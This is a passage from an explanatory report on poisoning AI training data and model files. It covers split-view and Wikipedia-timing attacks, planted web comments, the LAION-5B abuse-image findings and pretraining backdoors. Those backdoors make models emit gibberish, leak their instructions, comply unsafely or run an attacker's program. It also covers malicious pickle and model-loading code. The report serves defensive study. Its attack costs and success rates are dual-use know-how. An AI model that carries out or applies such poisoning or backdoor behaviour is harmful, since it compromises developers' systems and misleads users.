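where "prev" marks the previous snapshot. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting times. It does not publish the time for each article, but the researchers could work it out from the public record of edits. If a snapshot includes an edit made at 05:02 but lacks one made at 05:20, the copying happened in between. Articles just before and after it in the queue narrow the gap further. Most of the resulting predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best estimate of the true time.

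Suppose the dishonest ticket broker wants the article about the railway to name his firm as its official agent. His edit fails if he makes it after the snapshot has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the article could have been copied and survived until the latest. Even by this strict measure, an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of articles. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The median for other languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

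These figures come entirely from public records. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, because they thought it wrong to vandalise an encyclopedia for an experiment. Wikipedia would probably block an account that altered thousands of articles in a day, so the 6.5% is better read as the chance of success on a single article. The broker needs only a few articles, and he can try again at the next snapshot.

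Wikipedia matters less to large English models than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect roughly 0.004% of the collection. Models for other languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia, and some of the Wikipedias in those languages are also easier to poison.

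### What the defences cost

Curators can counter split-view poisoning simply by publishing a hash of every image along with its link, so that downloaders can discard any file that does not match. This works as long as the curators computed the hash before the attack and the downloaders check it.

A hash check also rejects images that changed for innocent reasons, since saving a picture at a different size or quality gives it a new hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 3.3 million images of CC-3M, downloaded in 2018, with what the same links returned in 2023. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Requiring matching hashes therefore discards 62% of the images still available, to prevent an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep most of them. COYO-700M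 came with perceptual hashes, but attackers can craft a harmful image that produces the expected hash.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed two changes. The first is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when a given article will be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, so if the copying is spread over 24 hours, a randomly timed bad edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). The second is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. This would cut the share of bad edits that survive from about 50% to 10%. Both changes have much smaller drawbacks than discarding most of a dataset, but they help less with articles that few people watch or with false statements subtle enough to pass for ordinary edits.

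All these defences depend on the maintainer being honest and on nobody having stolen the maintainer's upload key. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every released list, which would at least make it hard to secretly give different users different versions.

### What dataset providers adopted

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now include hashes of their images: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC-3M and its larger successor, Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks these hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

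The hashes are optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one. This preference is understandable because enforcing the hashes immediately loses data for the person training the model, while any harm from poisoning would fall mostly on the model's users. Even when hashes are published, they may not be checked. Two of the oldest datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts verified them. Three more large datasets released after the paper was public had no hashes.

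Reviewers of the paper complained that the attack worked only where standard protections were missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections. The reviewers were right that this kind of weakness was already known, but attackers can still exploit it.

Later work shows that people still build datasets from links and that the links keep decaying. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of 372 million DataComp links returned a file. Only 39.6% of the links gave a usable image, mainly because many pictures were too small. *Theia* (2026) downloads a collection of disaster photographs with a program that guards against incomplete files and error pages saved as images, and tries the next link on the list when one fails. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image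 Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes checking that links to a cleaned version of LAION's data are well formed and get a response.

These checks deal with accidental faults, and a domain that an attacker has bought would pass them easily because its links work and return complete, valid images. None of these three works measured how many of the domains are for sale, so they do not show whether the $60 price still holds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, treats expired domains as a current risk, but relies on a 2023 conference talk for this.

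Some newer datasets avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do this because it uses only pictures that its makers understand to be free of copyright. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs of dog droppings, offers identifiers computed from the data itself. These cannot lead to a different file, but somebody still has to host the data. *UMAMI* (2026), a dataset of food pictures, provides hashes for some of its images, but hashes cannot restore the five images that its makers accidentally overwrote.

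### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also leave a comment on someone else's page and wait for a crawler. This needs neither an expired domain nor careful timing, and hashes do not help, because the planted text really was on the page when the crawler copied it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a finished dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

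P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

To find the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran a standard text extractor. It kept 71.9% of them. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3. Rules of thumb about text quality let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% overall. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Altogether,

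0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This is small, but about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The planted text also barely affected how often pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

The 0.13% figure understates what a selective attacker could achieve. In earlier experiments, about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to plant that many. But most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, and the attacker can see this and skip it. On pages with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 successful comments would be enough, provided the next crawl visited those pages.

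It is uncertain whether real sites would accept the comments. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites. There, WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments, accepted anonymous posts. Many real sites block automated posting or have moderators, and saved pages do not show which sites do. The estimate also uses the filters of a single dataset.

Graf and colleagues found that text planted in online advertisements does not reach the training data, because Common Crawl saves each page before the scripts that load advertisements have run. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed the effect of nonsense strings meant to disrupt a model, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. A false claim like the broker's is therefore more likely to survive rewriting than a nonsense string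 is to keep its effect.

The paper suggests removing comments before filtering, or comparing two crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments with more suspicion. Comparing crawls would catch a recent burst of planted comments but not those already there at the first crawl. Website owners can help by requiring a login to post, but they gain little from protecting someone else's model.

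### The illegal images in LAION-5B

Harmful material can enter a dataset without any attacker. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse images. They mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises copies of known images even after small changes, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports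 3,226 suspected cases, including 1,008 that outside parties confirmed. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers examined a little over 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and thought their total was probably a significant undercount.

LAION said at the time that it had applied "rigorous filters" before releasing its datasets. Yet the images that Thiel matched were already in the databases of child-protection organisations, and nobody had thoroughly compared the datasets with those databases before. 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had already discussed the possibility of such images in 2021, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing some of them out in online forums since April 2023. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that the dataset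 seemed to him to have been built by enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complains in its account of the repair that it learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, which left it no time to act first. Withdrawing the list of links had limited effect because LAION never hosted the images, other people had copies of the list, and anyone who had downloaded the images had to delete them themselves. The withdrawal also did not change models already trained on the dataset.

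The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had compared the hashes of its images and links with some 16 million that child-protection organisations supplied, and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. It didn't have to open the images because it had already computed the hashes in March 2023, as a defence against data poisoning, in response to a study by Carlini and colleagues.

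LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the count covers only images that the organisations had already listed, and file hashes match only exact copies. A picture resized before LAION hashed it would not match; PhotoDNA was designed to recognise such altered copies. LAION itself concludes that current filters alone are not reliable enough.

The removed links made up about 0.00004% of the dataset. Known illegal images remained in this widely used collection for more than a year. A few thousand pictures altered to mislead a model would probably have lasted at least as long, because no organisation keeps a list of such pictures.

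### Private crawls and licensed data

Large AI laboratories do not depend only on public datasets. Split-view poisoning does not work against a laboratory that crawls the web itself and keeps the files, because there is no gap between curating the data and downloading it. Outsiders also have no published timetable for these crawls, although a website's owner can often see from the server's records when a crawler has visited. Someone who plants text and leaves it there does not need a timetable, and a private crawler may collect the text just as Common Crawl does. Graf and colleagues caution that the laboratories' crawlers may differ in scope, frequency and filtering, so the true chance of inclusion could be higher or lower than 0.13%.

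Licensing data closes off some routes. If a newspaper publisher supplies only its own articles, the broker cannot add one to the archive by buying an old domain or leaving a comment. But a laboratory that licenses text from a discussion forum is getting text written by strangers, and it relies on the forum's moderators to keep the broker out.

Outsiders don't know how much this reduces the risk. LAION points out that the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose how they assemble their data, and neither do the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, but outsiders can't tell whether that is true of current models. They also can't tell whether a laboratory still uses public lists of links, notices when a domain changes hands, or treats comments differently from articles.

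Keeping a dataset and its filters private makes some attacks harder. Graf and colleagues note that anyone can test planted text against an open dataset's published filters before posting it, but not against private ones. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the data for problems. Thiel could examine LAION-5B, the only dataset his study covered, because LAION had published it. Nobody outside a laboratory can run the same check on its private collection, so the lack of similar reports about those collections is not evidence that they are clean.

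## What planted documents do to a trained model

Planting a page in a training set achieves nothing unless the page changes what the trained model does. Experiments since 2024 show that a few hundred pages among hundreds of millions can be enough to produce one simple effect. The evidence for more harmful effects is mixed.

### How a document changes the weights

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the token that actually follows a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. For planted and legitimate documents alike, the computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

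Suppose a planted document contains an ordinary paragraph, then a made-up word, then random characters. The model gives the random characters a very low probability, so the penalty is high, and the update makes them slightly more likely. Training on clean documents has the opposite effect, because in them ordinary text follows ordinary paragraphs. Only the made-up word reliably predicts random characters, so after enough examples the model learns to produce them after that word, which becomes the trigger of a backdoor. Adding more clean documents does little to correct this, because they don't contain the word.

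A false belief works differently because honest pages may cover the same subject. If the dishonest ticket broker's pages call him the railway's official agent and the railway's own pages say it has no agents, training on the railway's pages counteracts the effect of training on his. His false claim would presumably have more effect on a subject that few other people write about.

### What an attacker might want

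Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested the first four aims in this table. Later work added the fifth.

| Aim | Trigger | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | A publisher puts the trigger on its pages so that assistants cannot use them |
| Leaking private text | Yes | A rival makes the railway's assistant repeat its standing instructions |
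| Unsafe compliance | Yes | A user gets an answer that the model would normally refuse to give |
| False belief or biased preference | No | The assistant recommends the broker to everyone who asks about tickets |
| Harmful commands or insecure code | Usually | A coding agent downloads and runs a stranger's program |

The first four effects manipulate the model's text. The fifth starts as manipulation and becomes machine compromise once a computer runs the command or code. Gibberish is the least useful to most attackers but the easiest to study, because researchers can measure it before the model has learned to hold a conversation. Unsafe compliance is harder to study at that stage because a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse anything.

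### The 250-document experiment

Until late 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of limited computing power. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

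Each planted document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 other texts, with and without the trigger, and let it continue them. They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

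Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably damaged.

With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. The attack failed with 100 planted documents.

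The figure of 250 is specific to this attack. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted examples in which English text switched to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, while their share of the data, from 0.1% to 5%, hardly mattered. But when they put the planted examples into batches that contained nothing else, the attack took about four batches of 1,024, or some 4,100 examples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates, so packing many examples into one update wastes most of them.

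They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For k poisoned examples in a set of n, they fitted this formula to the success rate:

success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

The formula puts the number of poisoned examples needed for 50% success at about 17 out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of each update mattered much more than the size of the set. In the set of 1,000, the largest updates they tried reduced the number needed to 20.

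Ninety examples would be less than half a percent of the railway company's 20,000 answered letters. But a poisoned example needs both a trigger and a bad answer, and the company's own staff write the answers, so a contractor who prepares the training examples is a more likely attacker than a passenger.

### A count or a percentage

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training set matters little for small models but a great deal for large ones. Souly and colleagues' planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number of the same length needed to fill 0.1% of a training set, the share Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

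| Training set | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 20.7 trillion tokens (JoyAI-LLM Flash) | 0.000002% | about 12.3 million |

If the success of poisoning depends on the percentage of training documents that are planted, each larger generation of models is harder to poison. If it depends on the number of planted documents, the attacker's work stays the same while the places to hide a document increase. Nobody has published a test at the size in the last row, which is about 80 times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used.

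Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data because 6.5% of Wikipedia could be altered, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data behind the first OLMo models. Multiplying the two gives almost 0.3% of the training set. The same calculation gives only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the argument does not support the 0.1% figure for a collection like that.

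Their own results are compatible with a fixed count. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. The gibberish attack clearly worked once planted text reached 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but did not clearly work at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The two teams used different documents and measures, but both sets of results put the threshold between 100,000 and a million tokens.

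There is also a hint that biased preferences follow the count. Graf and colleagues planted short texts favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They set the planted share as a percentage, but multiplying it by the size of each training set gives the amount of planted text:

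| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

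The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text as the smaller one, but after pretraining, a similar amount of planted text had shifted its preference about as much. Fine-tuning removed most of the larger model's shift. These models are tiny by current standards.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need a percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean models with models trained on a share ε of corrupted text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

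Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it trains. A simple argument gives a = 2. Training moves the weights towards the bottom of a valley in the penalty, and a small share of bad data moves them sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, height increases with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples that the simple argument ignores. Whatever the exact exponent, the general damage from a fixed number of documents shrinks as the dataset grows. They did not measure backdoors, but their result helps explain why a backdoor can work without noticeably lowering a model's general quality.

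### From gibberish to harmful commands

Making a model produce nonsense is much easier than making it do something specific and useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour may need more planted data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful case from start to finish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared.

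The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the harmful command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, but it gives higher figures than a single attempt would.

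With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for 92.7% of requests containing such a path and for 10.5% of those containing the rare string. It produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples without a trigger. The file path's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

But 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers lowered the share for the rare string, success in the run they used for comparison fell from 20% to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance, because they trained only one model at each of the lower levels. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues' command backdoor was therefore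 nearly useless with roughly the same amount of planted text that gave Souly and colleagues a reliable gibberish backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues measured success after several further rounds of training, and Souly and colleagues did so straight after pretraining.

The 250-document result therefore does not show how many documents an attacker would need to take over a computer. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer documents, so an attack of this kind that needs only a few cannot yet be ruled out. They also leave open whether pretraining data can teach a model to write subtly insecure code tailored to each program, which would be harder to spot than a fixed command.

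### What later training removes

Developers put a pretrained model through several more rounds of training before they release it. They usually start with instruction tuning, which uses example conversations. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct results. Planted web pages would matter much less if these rounds erased every backdoor.

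| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 7 billion | Instruction and preference | Up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leaking private text | 7 billion | Instruction and preference | Above 1 billion weights, more leakage than from a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe compliance | 7 billion | Instruction and preference | No consistent effect |
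| Zhang and colleagues | False beliefs and preferences | 7 billion | Instruction and preference | A consistent bias |
| Graf and colleagues | Biased preference | 1.3 billion | Instruction | 2 to 3 points, down from 11 to 19 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | 6.9 billion | Examples answered in English | Almost nothing |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a harmful command | 4 billion | All three kinds | 92.7% with a file path, 10.5% with a rare string |

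Later training seems to remove planted behaviour best when it directly opposes it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, removed planted compliance with such requests. In one test, training the model to answer German questions in English removed the switch to German. Standard training includes nothing that directly opposes producing gibberish after a made-up word, and that behaviour persisted.

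Two results do not fit this explanation. First, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded, although the instruction tuning data presumably contained little about Boeing and Airbus. Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences lasted, but they used larger models and a hundred pairs of claims instead of three. Second, Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others in which harmful backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. Hubinger's team inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so they may have been stronger than anything scattered web pages could produce.

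Findings on model size also conflict. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in tests by Hu and colleagues, but less of the bias in tests by Graf and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for leaking private text. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work in which a model with 72 billion weights learned hidden behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Because the poisoning in that work took place during fine-tuning, the result does not show whether large models keep such behaviour through later training. Current commercial models are probably much larger than any that these teams pretrained, and the results are too inconsistent to predict how poisoning would affect them.

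More training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened gradually over at least 1,700 further updates. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The backdoor survived when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through the data, which is probably roughly how an outsider's pages would arrive. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that opposed the planted behaviour cut the success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. A developer who knows what the backdoor does can therefore weaken it with fairly little work, but the railway company has never heard of the broker and so has no reason to write such examples.

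### Finding the documents before training

Ordinary quality filters do little to separate planted pages from honest ones, as Graf and colleagues found with planted comments. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for improbable text might catch gibberish, and that filters for offensive text might catch some examples of unsafe compliance. They expect most filters to miss false beliefs and examples that teach a model to leak private text, because both are in normal English. They tested none of these predictions. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has very little to detect.

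They conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every planted document. For a fixed count this seems too pessimistic. If 250 documents are enough and 100 are not, a filter that catches 60% of them would stop an attacker who plants exactly 250. An attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If it catches a share r, the number needed is

250 / (1 − r)

At r = 60% this is 625 documents, and at r = 99% it is 25,000. A filter can also wrongly remove many harmless documents, because developers already discard most of the crawl and losing another 1% would matter little. But they lack a way to recognise planted text.

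Searching for suspicious words will not always help either. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned to give a chosen response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

The attacker faces uncertainty too. The earlier estimate that about 6,300 successful comments could be enough counts each comment as a full planted document. But the comments averaged perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 for each document in the gibberish experiment. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need around 210,000 comments. Nobody has established which matters. An attacker also cannot test the result until the developer releases the model, possibly a year or more later, and if the attack fails, the attacker cannot tell whether the filters, the crawl or the later training stopped it.

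### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary tests of ability are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests and the clean ones 58.3%. Souly and colleagues found no significant difference on standard tests between poisoned and clean Pythia models. A careful attacker has good reason to keep a backdoor from affecting unrelated questions, because that would make it easier to notice.

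Even a slightly unusual trigger is impractical to find by guessing. With a typical vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. Guessing a similar trigger may not help, because the models that Souly and colleagues tested mostly behaved normally when given one. Pythia responded to some similar triggers just after poisoning, but further training on clean data soon made its response more specific to the real trigger, and so harder to detect.

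Researchers have developed more specialised methods, and Souly and colleagues describe five groups of them:

- Checking inputs for strange strings produces many false alarms, because real users type strange things.
- Some programs try to reconstruct the trigger, for example by looking for parts of the network that respond suspiciously.
- Rewording each question before the model sees it can break a trigger made of exact words, but may leave one that depends on meaning.
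- Retraining on clean examples may not work on large models.
- Scanners compare the internal patterns of a suspect model with those of clean and backdoored ones.

Souly and colleagues tried only one of these methods, retraining, on their own poisoned models. Retraining can weaken a backdoor but does not reveal whether a model has one, so their experiments provide no detection rates.

Hu and colleagues found that the model rarely produced the harmful command straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It produced the command after instruction tuning, even though that stage used only clean data. A developer who tested the model before instruction tuning and found nothing could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

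For agents, Hu and colleagues suggest checking each action before it runs. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to issue the command, so a rule requiring a person's approval before it runs downloaded programs would block this attack even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. Hu and colleagues did not measure how well such rules work. The rules also would not stop the broker's attack, because it produces only a sentence.

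Detecting false statements requires checking them against an independent source. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes a study by Alber and others in *Nature Medicine*. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce a model that might harm patients. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, names its reliance on a single dataset as a significant limitation. Medicine has large databases of established facts that a program can use to check a model's answers. No such database lists the ticket agents of every railway, although the railway could easily keep its own. An attacker who can edit the weights file does not need to plant documents. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports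 inserting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights.

### Confirmed cases

Souly, Zhang, Graf, Hu and their colleagues all experimented on models they controlled. None of them names a deployed large model that an outsider has demonstrably poisoned through its pretraining data. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts from planted documents to a realistically finished model. Hu and colleagues later came closer, but they used small models and planted the documents in the dataset themselves.

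The lack of a confirmed case in these papers is weak evidence that no attack has happened. To confirm an attack, an investigator would first have to notice the behaviour it caused, which for a backdoor means coming across the trigger. They would then have to find the planted documents in the training data, which most commercial developers keep private, and show that those documents caused the behaviour, most convincingly by training a similar model without them. For a large model, only the developer could realistically do this, and it would be extremely expensive.

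The first step is even harder when there is no trigger. If an assistant recommends the broker, it may have learned to do so from planted pages, honest praise from customers, or ordinary advertising. It may also have invented the claim or fetched his website while answering. Asking again with retrieval switched off would test the last possibility. No simple test separates the others, so even the broker could not be certain that his pages caused the recommendation.

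Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones survive training. This would show directly whether a few hundred documents are enough to backdoor a commercial model, and would provide realistic backdoors for testing detection methods. Outsiders would learn the results only if the developers published them.

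## Model files and the sites that host them

Someone who publishes a model can train, test and correct it before anyone else sees it, while someone who plants web pages has to guess how they will affect training. The railway company downloaded its base model from a hub, so it depends on whoever published that model. The download can also harm the company's computers directly, because some model files contain code that runs when a program opens them.

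### What happens when a model loads

A model on a hub is usually a folder of files, which developers call a repository. It contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and sometimes Python programs. To load the model, a program on the user's server reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills in the weights.

For years, most users of PyTorch, the main library for building and training models, saved their weights with pickle, a tool that comes with Python. Pickle can save almost any Python object because it writes a short program for rebuilding the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how this program runs. A small interpreter inside Python carries out the file's instructions in order. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on a stack of values. Others import a function by name and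 call it with values from the stack. When the instructions end, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

Pickle lets a file call functions as it loads. An ordinary file might call PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of numbers, once for each block, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run before anyone has a model to test. They have the same permissions as the program that loads the file, so on the railway's server they could copy the key for the commercial provider. This is machine compromise, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

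People have warned publicly about pickle since at least 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. To run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, whereas pickle lets files call functions as a normal feature. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library, and Kellas and colleagues report that people consider the format secure after independent audits.

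The format achieves this by leaving out the code that defines the network, so that code has to come from somewhere else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that if the code comes from an unchecked source, this only moves the problem. Popular libraries include the code for common kinds of model. For an unusual model, the repository may supply its own Python files, which are supposed to run only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting.

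ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a repository posing as a version of Meta's Llama. Its configuration file pointed to a program that stole credentials, and loading the model with the required setting on would run that program before any weights were read. A later repository from the same account contained no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

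Leaving the setting off has not always been enough to block custom code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so code it had not checked could still run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May, almost three months before the researchers published their analysis.

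A format can also be unsafe without using pickle. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two libraries that describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text format. They found six flaws that let an attacker's model run code while loading. Most arose because the loader converted parts of the text into Python functions without checking them strictly enough. Keras had a "safe mode" meant to block dangerous code, but Google's security staff told the researchers that they would no longer treat it as a security boundary, writing, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The developers of both libraries fixed all six flaws. Safetensors avoids this kind of flaw because it can express much less.

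### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch kept pickle but added a stricter way to load it, called weights-only mode, in late 2022. The loader still follows pickle's instructions, but it imports only functions on a short approved list, which covers what it needs to rebuild blocks of numbers and simple values. Weights-only mode became the default in version 2.6.

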